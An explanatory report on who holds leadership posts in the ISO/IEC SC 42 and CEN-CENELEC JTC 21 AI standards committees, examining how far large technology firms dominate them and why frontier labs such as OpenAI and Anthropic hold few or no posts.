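# Big Tech capture of AI standards-setting: who holds the leadership posts, and whether frontier AI labs are among them

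## How AI standards are made and which posts carry influence

An AI standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to build, test, describe or manage an AI system. Some standards are technical, such as a data format or a test for bias. Others cover management: the processes, records and responsibilities an organisation should have. Most come from standards bodies, usually private organisations in which experts, many of them company employees, agree on a text. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint AI subcommittee called SC 42. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC run a joint AI committee called JTC 21.

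Whether large technology firms dominate the writing of AI standards is a separate question from whether frontier labs, the companies and divisions that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold leadership posts, though people often treat the two as one. A committee with officers from IBM, Oracle and Huawei, for example, would be led by large technology firms but have nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. An AI start-up could also lead work on a standard without a large technology firm, by writing and maintaining its own protocol.

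### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are countries, not companies. Each country is represented by a national body, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in Britain, and has one vote in a joint committee. A company takes part by joining its country's mirror committee, which settles the national position, and by getting the national body to appoint its employees as experts. The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for both organisations, also allows outside groups to take part as "liaisons", but only if they are not-for-profit, so a firm can use this route only through a trade association or a consortium.

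The current edition of the rulebook took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced a separate supplement for SC 42's parent committee, as ISO (2026) announced in May. The AI standards already published were developed under earlier editions, which had much the same stages.

A national body that wants an international standard on, for example, testing AI agents files a proposal. The committee's secretariat or a liaison organisation of the highest category can also file one. The proposer must supply at least an outline, should try to supply a first draft, and nominates the project leader. The committee then votes, normally over 12 weeks. Its "P-members" are the countries that have undertaken to vote and contribute, and two-thirds of those that vote must approve. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the approving countries must also promise experts. Proposing a standard carries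 influence because everyone who joins later starts from the proposer's text.

The project next goes to a working group, which drafts most of the wording. Its experts act in a personal capacity and cast no national votes. The convenor calls and chairs the meetings, according to an ISO toolkit for new convenors, and is responsible for the group's projects. The project leader usually leads discussion of the draft. A project editor, if the committee appoints one, writes the agreed changes into it and must follow the group's instructions. The editor still has some influence over what the text requires, because a group rarely dictates every word and the editor has to turn requests like "make this clearer" into sentences.

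When the group agrees on a working draft, it becomes a committee draft, and the national bodies get at least eight weeks to comment. This is the main stage for changing the substance. The committee must respond to every comment but can reject it. The secretariat compiles the comments and, with the chair and project leader, proposes what to do next. If the proposal is to move on and two or more P-members object, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting, where each country's head of delegation speaks for it. The chair can skip the committee stage if the convenor or project leader has proposed this and consulted the experts.

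All national bodies, including those not on the committee, then have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. The second condition is often harder to meet. If 32 P-members vote and no other country does, a result of 23 to 9 fails despite 72 per cent support, because 28 per cent of the votes are against. One company in one country cannot come close to blocking a text this way. A multinational with employees in a dozen mirror committees has a better chance, if it can persuade each committee.

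The working group deals with the comments from that vote. If it makes technical changes, a final draft normally goes out for a six-week vote under the same thresholds, in which national bodies can accept or reject the draft but not change its substance. Publication follows within about six weeks. A project that has not reached this final stage after 36 months lapses unless it gets a single extension of up to 12 months, so anyone who would prefer no standard has a reason to delay.

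The posts differ in how people get them and in how close they sit to the text.

| Post | Who fills it | What the holder can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of a subcommittee | The secretariat nominates; the parent committee approves by two-thirds | Judges consensus and decides when a draft goes to the enquiry vote | No vote; nine years at most |
| Secretariat | A national body, which appoints a committee manager | Sets agendas, prepares drafts, compiles comments and proposes how to handle them | Must follow the committee's decisions |
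| Convenor | The committee, for terms of up to three years without a cap on their number | Runs the working group and reports its recommendations | Other candidates can stand at the end of each term |
| Project leader | The proposer nominates; the committee appoints | Manages one standard and leads discussion of it | Reports to the convenor |
| Project editor | The committee, from the group's members | Writes changes into the draft | Must follow the group's instructions |
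| Head of delegation | The national body | Speaks for the country at committee meetings | Must keep to the national position |

The Directives require chairs, secretariats, convenors, project leaders and editors to act in a "purely international capacity" and set aside their national position. This requirement does not mention employers, although an employer usually pays the officer's salary and travel. A list of posts by country can therefore look quite different from a list by company. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024), a Brookings Institution report, found that people from EU member states held most of the secretariat positions in ISO and IEC, but this does not show which firms they worked for.

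### What consensus means

Committees vote on proposals and on late drafts. In between they work by consensus, which the Directives define using ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardisation. Consensus is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It requires an effort to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but not unanimity.

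The chair's judgement counts most when a committee is divided, because its leadership decides, case by case, which interests are "concerned" and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. If it does not, the leadership records the objection and carries on. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection but need not succeed, and the objector can appeal. If doubt remains about a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

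The definition also favours people who can attend regularly, because an objection counts as sustained only if someone raises it at minuted meetings and maintains it. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law review article in favour of governing AI through private standards, concede that big companies commonly employ full-time standards specialists. These specialists can follow every proposal and file detailed ones of their own, which a charity with one part-time expert cannot do even where the body is formally open to all.

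### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO and CEN standards are voluntary, but they gain force when a law, customer, auditor or court starts to rely on them.

The strongest case is the European harmonised standard. The European Commission described the steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into how the AI standards are made. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies, they draft the standard, and the Commission assesses it. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the provider does not comply. A provider may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove for itself that it meets the law.

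The first standard to go through this process for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is EN 18286. It sets requirements for a quality management system, the internal procedures and documentation a provider uses to control how it develops and maintains its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its start of application to 14 October, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard is early because the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk obligations.

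Others are still in draft, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out to national members for enquiry in May. Once such a text becomes a European standard, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard, so wording settled in one working group ends up in the national standards of every member country.

The Commission has much more power over whether a standard gains legal effect than over its wording. It can decline to cite a standard, and Parliament and the member states can also object after citation. But in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that once legal conditions are satisfied, it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, who attend meetings and advise on the law but do not draft or vote. The Commission does pay some of the people who work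 on standards, through the StandICT fellowship programme, which its FAQ puts at over €7 million for more than 900 European experts. The programme's entry for EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists one of those fellows, Christian Grafenauer of Germany, as a convenor.

Outside Europe's system, the pressure to follow standards is commercial or judicial. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, urges governments to use market-driven standards in their purchasing rules instead of their own requirements. It adds that management standards make it easier for companies to conclude contracts with each other. An independent auditor can also certify that an organisation meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and customers can ask to see the certificate. The Chamber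 represents business and has an interest in this arrangement, but its account of the mechanism is uncontroversial.

If an AI system injures someone and the victim sues for negligence, Mueller and Yoo write, the firm can cite its adherence to a widely accepted standard as evidence that it behaved reasonably. This evidence is not conclusive, but the people who agreed on the standard's wording years before the lawsuit may have helped define what counts as reasonable care.

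### Formal bodies, consortia and de facto standards

ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are formal bodies that decide through national members. The IEEE, an engineers' association that also issues AI standards, decides through its own members, as Kerry notes. Companies and other organisations also set up consortia around particular technologies. One, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, works on ways to record where images and other media come from. The influential posts in consortia have other names, such as board member, steering committee member or lead maintainer of a specification, and companies can often hold them without going through a national body.

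A de facto standard can form without a committee when one firm releases a design and so many others adopt it that switching away becomes expensive. Mueller and Yoo cite CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for computing on its chips, which was once nearly indispensable for training advanced models. Nvidia gained this influence without holding a chair or convenorship, so a count of leadership posts would miss it.

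Companies can also choose which standards body to work through. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were frustrated with the slow pace of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Mueller and Yoo regard such competition as healthy on the whole because it keeps standards bodies responsive. They acknowledge the worry that firms will move to whichever body has the weakest rules, but argue that a visibly weak standard provokes public anger and then regulation. That argument depends on public attention, and the public may not notice weaknesses in a technical specification.

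### Two claims and two counts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, told the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". Mueller and Yoo argue that the threat of corporate dominance may be "somewhat exaggerated", because chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application firms want different things.

Neither claim is specifically about the frontier labs, and testing either against a list of officers requires definitions. "Big Tech" here means very large, established technology firms, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Oracle and Huawei. A "frontier lab" is a company or division that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A "stand-alone lab" is a frontier lab outside any Big Tech firm, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The first two categories overlap. Google is also a frontier lab through Google DeepMind,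 and Microsoft and Meta train their own models.

This report counts the posts that frontier labs hold in two ways. The narrow count includes only people from stand-alone labs. The broad count adds people from Big Tech firms that have a lab inside them, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Officer lists tend to name an employer and not a division, so the broad count includes even Google employees who have never worked with the model developers, and is best read as an upper limit. The narrow count can undercount, since it leaves out Google DeepMind, one of the leading labs.

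## ISO/IEC SC 42: who leads the international AI committee

SC 42 publishes its officers' names, so it is a good place to try the two counts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), an annual report to the parent committee JTC 1, puts the membership at 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies. That is about 15 per cent more than a year earlier. More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 people attend each plenary, half of them online. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 documents and was working on another 61.

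The plan names the chair, the committee manager, two secretaries and 15 convenors, which makes 19 posts. SC 42 has five working groups (WGs) of its own and six joint working groups (JWGs), each covering a subject it shares with another committee, such as health informatics. The other committee may supply a second convenor. Eighteen people hold the 19 posts, because Aditya Mohan of Ireland is both secretary of WG 3 and a convenor of JWG 7. The United States and Ireland have four posts each, Japan has three, Britain has two, and six other countries have one each. The plan lists each officer's national body but not their employer.

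### The same officers by country and by employer

The chair, Wael William Diab, is listed under the United States. *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation into the people who write Europe's AI standards, describes Diab as a vice-president of Huawei's research and development arm. It also identifies Marta Janczarski, who convenes WG 1 on foundational standards and is listed under Ireland, as a Microsoft employee. The country listings therefore do not show that one post is held by an employee of a Chinese company and the other by an employee of an American one.

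The country label shows only which national body put the person forward, and it can change while the person's work stays the same. According to an older RegHorizon biography, *Marta Janczarski*, she was a Canadian expert when she was elected editor of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. NSAI's *Annual Report 2024* later counted that editorship among the leadership roles of Ireland's experts, along with the convenorships of WG 1 and WG 3.

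Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of Big Tech, relied on interviews, LinkedIn profiles and public documents from around the end of 2024. It is therefore a second-hand source for both employers, though a wrong job title would have been easy to refute. A conference biography, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Wael William Diab* (2025), describes the chair as a strategist with more than 25 years of executive experience at Fortune 500 companies in Silicon Valley.

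The committees' own pages list two more employers. Heather Benko, the committee manager, works for the secretariat, which ANSI runs. A speaker biography in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*, undated but several years old, lists Adam Leon Smith as chief technology officer of a company called Dragonfly. Employers marked "not checked" in the table may well be public.

| Post in the 2025 plan | Holder | Listed under | Employer, with date |
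|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Wael William Diab | United States | Huawei, about end of 2024 (second-hand) |
| Committee manager | Heather Benko | United States | ANSI, 2025 |
| WG 1 convenor, foundational standards | Marta Janczarski | Ireland | Microsoft, about end of 2024 (second-hand) |
| WG 2 convenor, data | David Boyd | United States | Not checked |
| WG 3 convenor, trustworthiness | David Filip | Ireland | Not checked |
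| WG 3 secretary | Aditya Mohan | Ireland | Not checked |
| WG 4 convenor, use cases | Nobuhiro Hosokawa | Japan | Not checked |
| WG 4 secretary | Yuchang Cheng | Japan | Not checked |
| WG 5 convenor, computational approaches | Ning Sun | China | Not checked |
| JWG 2 convenor, testing | Adam Leon Smith | United Kingdom | Dragonfly, undated biography |
| JWG 2 convenor for the partner committee | Stuart Reid | United Kingdom | Not checked |
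| JWG 3 convenor, health informatics | Shusaku Tsumoto | Japan | Not checked |
| JWG 4 convenor, functional safety | Riccardo Mariani | Italy | Not checked |
| JWG 5 convenor, natural language processing | Lauriane Aufrant | France | Not checked |
| JWG 5 convenor for the partner committee | Avashlin Moodley | South Africa | Not checked |
| JWG 6 convenor, conformity assessment | Martina Paul | Switzerland | Not checked |
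| JWG 6 convenor for the partner committee | Graeme Drake | Australia | Not checked |
| JWG 7 convenor, financial systems | Aditya Mohan | Ireland | Not checked |
| JWG 7 convenor for the partner committee | Jim Northey | United States | Not checked |

People from Big Tech therefore hold at least two of the 19 posts, including the most senior one. On the broad count, frontier labs hold one post, Janczarski's, because Microsoft trains its own models. The count would be two if Huawei, which also trains large models, were considered a frontier developer. The narrow count is zero, since none of the four officers with a known employer works for a stand-alone lab. All three figures are minimums because 15 posts remain unchecked.

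The Big Tech figure is probably too low. Corporate Europe Observatory found that SC 42's convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had worked at Microsoft for 17 years, but it did not name them. Two convenors stepped down at the end of 2024, so at least one of the three employees was probably still a convenor under the 2025 plan. If all three were, and if Fujitsu and Nvidia count as Big Tech, the total rises to five.

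The group's sources went further and described international participation as "nearly exclusively Big Tech". India's contingent does not fit that description. BIS's *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, a mid-2024 document from India's national body, shows that the experts' employers include the Indian IT firms Infosys and TCS, several universities, government bodies and the Indian arms of Intel and Samsung. It lists nobody from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Oracle or Huawei. India is only one of 49 participating countries and may be unusual.

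The Indian list also supports part of the critics' case, because a committee with a varied membership on paper can still depend on the few people whose jobs allow them to take part. BIS had asked its experts whether they were still contributing. It noted beside more than 30 of the 86 entries that it had received no further response, and proposed removing those people from the groups concerned.

Holding the leadership posts does not guarantee control of the work programme. The United States supplies both the chair and the secretariat, yet when its delegation objected to four proposed projects at the October 2024 plenary, the committee sent all four to a vote of the national bodies anyway, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The following year's plan included two of the subjects among its new areas of work, a framework for describing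 machine learning models and guidance on the quality of generative AI output. This evidence concerns a country's influence rather than a company's.

### Turnover, and what changed in 2026

SC 42's November 2024 officer list has 17 posts. By the 2025 plan, three of these had new holders, and the new JWG 7 had added two more posts. Paul Cotton of Canada and Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan, who had convened WG 1 and WG 4 respectively from the start, both left at the end of 2024.

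Most of the vacancies went to insiders. Janczarski, already the editor of ISO/IEC 42001, succeeded Cotton. Hosokawa moved up from secretary to convenor of WG 4, and Cheng, who was editing the committee's collection of AI use cases in 2020, became secretary. Mohan was already secretary of WG 3 when he took on JWG 7. Ning Sun had earlier moved up from secretary to convenor of WG 5. People usually seem to get posts after years of service, so a company that has only just started sending people will have few candidates.

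Less public information is available for 2026, but ISO's committee page still listed Diab as chair in June, with a term that runs to the end of 2027. By then he will have led SC 42 for more than nine years, counting from its first meeting in April 2018, so the rulebook's limit on how long a chair can serve should force a change. The page does not list convenors. The October 2024 resolutions gave the convenors of WG 1, WG 3 and WG 4, and Smith in JWG 2, terms from 2025 to 2027, so they should still be in office unless they resigned.

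The more important change was in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. In November 2025 it chose Laura Lindsay as chair-elect for 2026 and chair for 2027 to 2029 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *JTC 1 Plenary 10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China*, 2025). ISO's Technical Management Board approved the appointment for ISO on 7 January 2026. Its decision, reproduced in the Japanese Standards Association's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), lists ANSI as the body that nominated her but doesn't list an employer. Lindsay's July 2024 slides, *Technology Convergence and Standards Readiness*, list her as a standards strategist at Microsoft. In May 2026 she also became convenor of two JTC 1 groups, one of which coordinates work on the metaverse (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *JTC 1 Plenary, 4 – 8 May 2026, São Paulo, Brazil*, 2026).

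If Lindsay is still at Microsoft, a Microsoft employee will chair JTC 1 when it considers who should succeed Diab. She will have limited influence over the choice, because ANSI makes the nomination and she will have no vote. Still, for most of 2027 people from two very large technology firms may chair the AI committee and the committee above it.

### Project editors

Editors work more closely on the text of standards than chairs do, and SC 42 has many more of them. The October 2024 resolutions reappointed 25 people to 27 editor or co-editor positions. Germany, Britain and Japan had four each. The United States had two, both held by Stephen Kwan. Judging by country alone, American companies might seem to have had little part in the drafting.

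Some editors' employers are public. Peter Deussen, whom the committee lists under Germany, edited ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. His slides from November 2022, *SC 42* (2022), include a Microsoft email address for him. The Indian list identifies several more editors' employers, and the workshop biographies add Arnault Ioualalen, who co-founded the French company Numalis to check how robust AI algorithms are.

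| Editor | Document | Listed under | Employer, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Janczarski | ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Ireland | Microsoft, about end of 2024 (second-hand) |
| Peter Deussen | ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Germany | Microsoft, November 2022 |
| Adam Leon Smith | ISO/IEC 24970, logging; TS 12791, treatment of bias | United Kingdom | Dragonfly, undated biography |
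| Arnault Ioualalen | ISO/IEC 24029-3, robustness of neural networks | France | Numalis, undated biography |
| Raghavendra Bhat | TS 17847, verification and validation (co-editor) | India | Intel, mid-2024 |
| Nisheeth Srivastava | ISO/IEC 42106, benchmarking of quality | India | IIT Kanpur, mid-2024 |
| Srinivas Poosarla | Proposed guidance on removing identities from training data | India | Infosys, mid-2024 |
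| Shrikant Bhat | Proposed guidance on the quality of generative AI output | India | ABB, mid-2024 |

Two of these eight editors worked for Microsoft at the dates given, and a third worked for Intel, which some would also call Big Tech. None worked for a stand-alone lab. The eight include only editors whose employers are listed on public pages, so the proportions are weak evidence about editors in general.

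In a second sample, Corporate Europe Observatory found seven ISO/IEC standards relevant to Europe's AI work that had a listed editor. Six of the editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Janczarski and Deussen may be the two from Microsoft, so the samples should not be added together. Both samples suggest that company employees do much of the editing and that Microsoft has a larger share than any other firm identified so far. Microsoft's two editors also worked on documents that organisations use to show they manage AI responsibly, which are likely to reach more companies than a technical report on benchmarking.

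This report relies on lists like these because no published tally of leadership posts by employer seems to exist for ISO, IEEE, the European telecommunications body ETSI or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The nearest substitute is a 2004 study of ISO, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. It found that industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, while NGOs made up 3 per cent. But it measured participation rather than leadership, and it predates SC 42 by more than a decade. The Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi also found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, so they interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*

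### What the labs say about their own part

Among the stand-alone labs, OpenAI has made the clearest public statement about its role in SC 42. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company participates in the committee but does not claim a post there. The leadership roles it lists are in consortia and new organisations: OpenAI serves on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and it helped found the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers), the Agentic AI Foundation, and Appia, a new body for assessment criteria. OpenAI probably held no SC 42 convenorship when it wrote the list, since it would have had good reason to mention one alongside its steering committee seat.

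OpenAI has an AI Standards Lead, Esther Tetruashvily. She said on a panel in India in February 2026 that OpenAI had just obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). A company can be certified to the standard without having helped write it.

Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, on the same panel, said her company was among those that "have not invested heavily in the standard space in the past". She said standards were now a top priority because legislators had written rules that refer to unfinished standards, which her company needed in order to comply. She was speaking for the lab, and Google as a whole has a much longer history in standards work.

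Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as an early user of ISO/IEC 42001, but using the standard does not show that the company helped write it. It is unclear whether any Anthropic staff sit on a national mirror committee for SC 42.

The labs could also work through associations. ISO's list of outside organisations with liaison status at SC 42 has 25 in the highest category, which allows them to propose standards. They include MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, the Partnership on AI, the European Trade Union Confederation and Consumers International. The Frontier Model Forum is not on the list, although its executive director, Chris Meserole, told the India panel that best practices for managing frontier risks now needed to "graduate into actual formal standards".

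### Why the labs hold so few posts

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, as largely absent from formal standards work. They attributed this mainly to the companies having no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn how. OpenAI says it participates, which suggests that the interviewees' description is now out of date on membership, though perhaps not on leadership.

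The lack of incentive follows from the kind of standard SC 42 writes. A company can still run and sell a language model that ignores a standard on bias, whereas a railway wagon built to the wrong gauge cannot use the track, so its manufacturer needs the standard. On the India panel, Etienne Chaponniere of the chip maker Qualcomm said that telecoms companies cannot ship products that do not comply with standards, while AI safety standards typically arrive after the products.

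The slow pace of ISO work is another common explanation. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, and some take longer. In April 2023 SC 42 agreed to hold a vote on starting a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities. In October 2024 it extended the project by nine months, over a British objection, and moved publication to April 2027. A lab may release several generations of models in those four years. In the plan's list of future topics, WG 5 places a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence) five or more years away.

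Microsoft has a long history of selling to businesses and governments that ask for certificates, and it has employees who know the standards procedures. Until recently, the labs lacked that combination. The slow pace of standards work does not fully explain the labs' position, because Microsoft also releases AI products quickly and still supplies a convenor and editors. Their youth does not fully explain it either, because Google DeepMind is well over a decade old and belongs to a company with experienced standards staff. One Oxford interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Another contrasted people whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

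The labs put more weight on the state of the science. Tetruashvily said that OpenAI was still working out which of its methods could be standardised and where the research had not caught up. Rebecca Weiss, who runs MLCommons, explained the difficulty on the same panel. She defined a benchmark as a taxonomy of the behaviour to measure, a dataset and a system that evaluates the answers. Together these should yield an estimate of how likely a risky behaviour is under stated conditions. A benchmark cannot determine whether that likelihood is acceptable, and a hospital and a games company may reasonably disagree about that.

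The uncertainty of the science is a good reason not to fix a detailed test in a standard that will take three years to publish, but a weaker reason for the labs to stay off the committee. The people closest to the science can tell a committee which requirements are premature, and a convenor or editor is well placed to act on that advice. The labs have probably lost little by being absent, because they could pursue the same questions in consortia and with government institutes that move faster.

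That calculation is changing because regulators now refer to standards and, as Tetruashvily noted, business customers want a shared way to compare their own risk controls with the model developer's. If the 18-month estimate is right, a lab employee who joined a mirror committee in early 2026 will be ready in the second half of 2027. The terms of the chair and at least four convenors end that December. The 2028 appointments will be the first for which the stand-alone labs could offer candidates with some experience, and they will show whether the labs want such posts.

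### The case for working with faster institutions

Roberts and Ziosi doubt that formal bodies should try to keep up with frontier models. Their case study was fairness in large language models. Earlier research on bias dealt mostly with systems that sort people or things into categories, where researchers can compare, for example, how many men and women a hiring tool selects. A language model produces text for many purposes, its developer updates it often, and other companies build their own products on top of it. Experts have not agreed on how to measure fairness in such models, so a body that works by consensus has little to put in a standard.

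The paper considers three responses. One is for newer organisations to replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force succeeded and ISO's competing effort failed. Roberts and Ziosi think the comparison fails because internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, while AI companies have weaker reasons to agree on strict safety rules unless pressed. Formal bodies already have links to governments and certification schemes that can supply some of that pressure.

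ISO and IEC could instead make more use of their accelerated procedures, which let an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. But these are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved.

Roberts and Ziosi therefore favour having SC 42 write general standards on settled matters, which they call "trailing-edge" issues, such as management processes and risk procedures. Consortia and government AI safety institutes would write the detailed, frequently changing specifications for testing. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model for certain risks, and a benchmark from MLCommons could supply the current method.

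This fits what SC 42 does well, and part of it is already in place. SC 42 approved its liaison with MLCommons in October 2024 and named five people to represent it there. Roberts and Ziosi thought links with the government institutes looked weak, and none of those institutes appears on ISO's 2026 list of liaison organisations.

The proposal has a drawback that Roberts and Ziosi do not fully address. Much of a testing requirement's practical effect depends on which behaviours are tested, with what data, and how the results are scored. Moving those decisions out of SC 42 would take them from a system in which 49 countries can vote and give them to organisations that, as Roberts and Ziosi observe, work more closely with the advanced AI companies. They warn that ISO's fast procedures create a risk of corporate capture, and the same warning applies to their preferred partners. Weiss, whose organisation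 would gain from the arrangement, told the India panel that the consensus on what is good enough should probably not come from industry alone. A partnership could meet that concern if the consortia opened their drafting to outsiders and published the names and employers of the people who hold their posts.

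## JTC 21: who sits on the European AI committee and its national delegations

JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the AI Act, is harder to examine than SC 42 because it does not publish a list of its members. Members can look one another up on an internal platform, but it shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The fullest public evidence on employers is a list that Corporate Europe Observatory compiled for its January 2025 study of the committee.

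The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards and left out ETSI, the European telecommunications body. According to the study, the reported reason was that US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI.

### The 143 people

The group's researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. This produced 143 names. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 worked for consultancies, 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29 fall outside those four groups.

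Companies and consultancies account for 78 people, or 55 per cent, but many of them are not Big Tech firms. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, in fields including telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity. Most of these firms had one person on the list, though Philips and the testing company DEKRA had two each.

The largest technology firms had more. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. Those 15 people make up about 10 per cent of the sample and 28 per cent of the company representatives. Including former employees and consultants raises the share.

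| People counted as Big Tech | Number | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff of Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google | 15 | 10% |
| The same, plus one person from Oracle | 16 | 11% |
| The same, plus 11 former staff of Microsoft, IBM, Google and Huawei | 27 | 19% |
| The same, plus all 24 consultants | 51 | 36% |
| For comparison: all companies and consultancies | 78 | 55% |

The numbers for Google and Oracle are minimums. The 36 per cent figure is well short of a majority, and even that is almost certainly too high. It treats every former employee as still speaking for the old firm and every consultant as working for Big Tech, and it counts twice anyone who left IBM to become a consultant.

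The 55 per cent figure supports the claim that business as a whole has a narrow majority on JTC 21, but none of these figures shows that Big Tech dominates it numerically. The critics' strongest figures are that the five firms had at least 15 people on the committee, while all of civil society had 13. The rest of their case depends on how active those 15 people are and how they work together, which a headcount cannot measure.

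The study does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or any other stand-alone lab as a participant, and an American lab is unlikely to be among the unnamed companies. Nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, or about 13 people, worked for US firms. The seven US firms that the study names (Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm) already account for at least 14, so one of the figures must be slightly off and there is no room for another US firm. A European lab such as France's Mistral could still be among the unnamed European companies.

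The narrow count of frontier lab staff is therefore zero, at least for the American labs. The broad count is five, with four from Microsoft and one from Google, or seven if it includes Amazon, which also trains its own models. That is 3 to 5 per cent of the sample. These are ordinary members, and most of them may hold no post.

### How far to trust the count

The list is incomplete. In January 2025 the European Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 registered experts (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025), so the researchers had found at most about 70 per cent of them. If the missing experts had the same mix of employers, the five firms would have about 21 people in a committee of 200. If all 57 missing experts worked for those firms, which is very unlikely, the firms would have 72 people, or 36 per cent.

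The list also relies on self-reporting, which could be biased, although Corporate Europe Observatory writes that there is no reason to assume so. Consultants seeking clients have much more reason than civil servants to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, so the list may overstate the consultancies' share. Big Tech's share could be too high or too low, since some firms like to advertise their standards work and others may prefer that their staff not mention it. Several of the group's sources thought the list looked accurate, but the group could not confirm every name.

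Consultants are the largest unknown, because they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. Some sources suggested that large corporations pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the corporations have no office. The study names no example, so the claim relies on insiders' accounts. If the practice is common, the 10 per cent figure is too low.

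Confidentiality rules make this hard to check. The study quotes the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as committing participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The European Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman gives a longer version that is narrower in scope. It applies when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Under that wording, experts can name their own employer and any colleague who agrees to be named. But people on the committee seem to read the rule more broadly. One participant from a non-profit told the researchers that the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

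In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire, and the results appear to contradict the first set of figures. According to the European Commission, they show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

Whether business has a majority may depend on how consultants are classified. Companies make up 38 per cent of the sample of 143. Counting the 24 consultants as business raises that share to 55 per cent, while counting them as independents gives everyone other than companies a 62 per cent majority. A self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire could honestly have ticked "independent". The results are on the internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many people responded or how the task group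 defined its categories.

### How one company joins several countries

As in SC 42, companies take part through national bodies. A company can pay a membership fee to the body of any country where it has a branch, then ask to join its delegation. A small German firm can do this only through DIN, Germany's national body, while Google can do it in every country where it has an office. The fee is trivial for a company of Google's size.

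The company's employees can argue for the same position in several mirror committees, so that those countries arrive at the European meeting already in agreement, and can then support one another in the working group. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a large firm would do best to send its strongest people to Germany and France and "then echo everywhere".

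Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert from one country defending a comment by an expert from another when both worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to say much the same thing, and then finding out that "they all have the same line manager".

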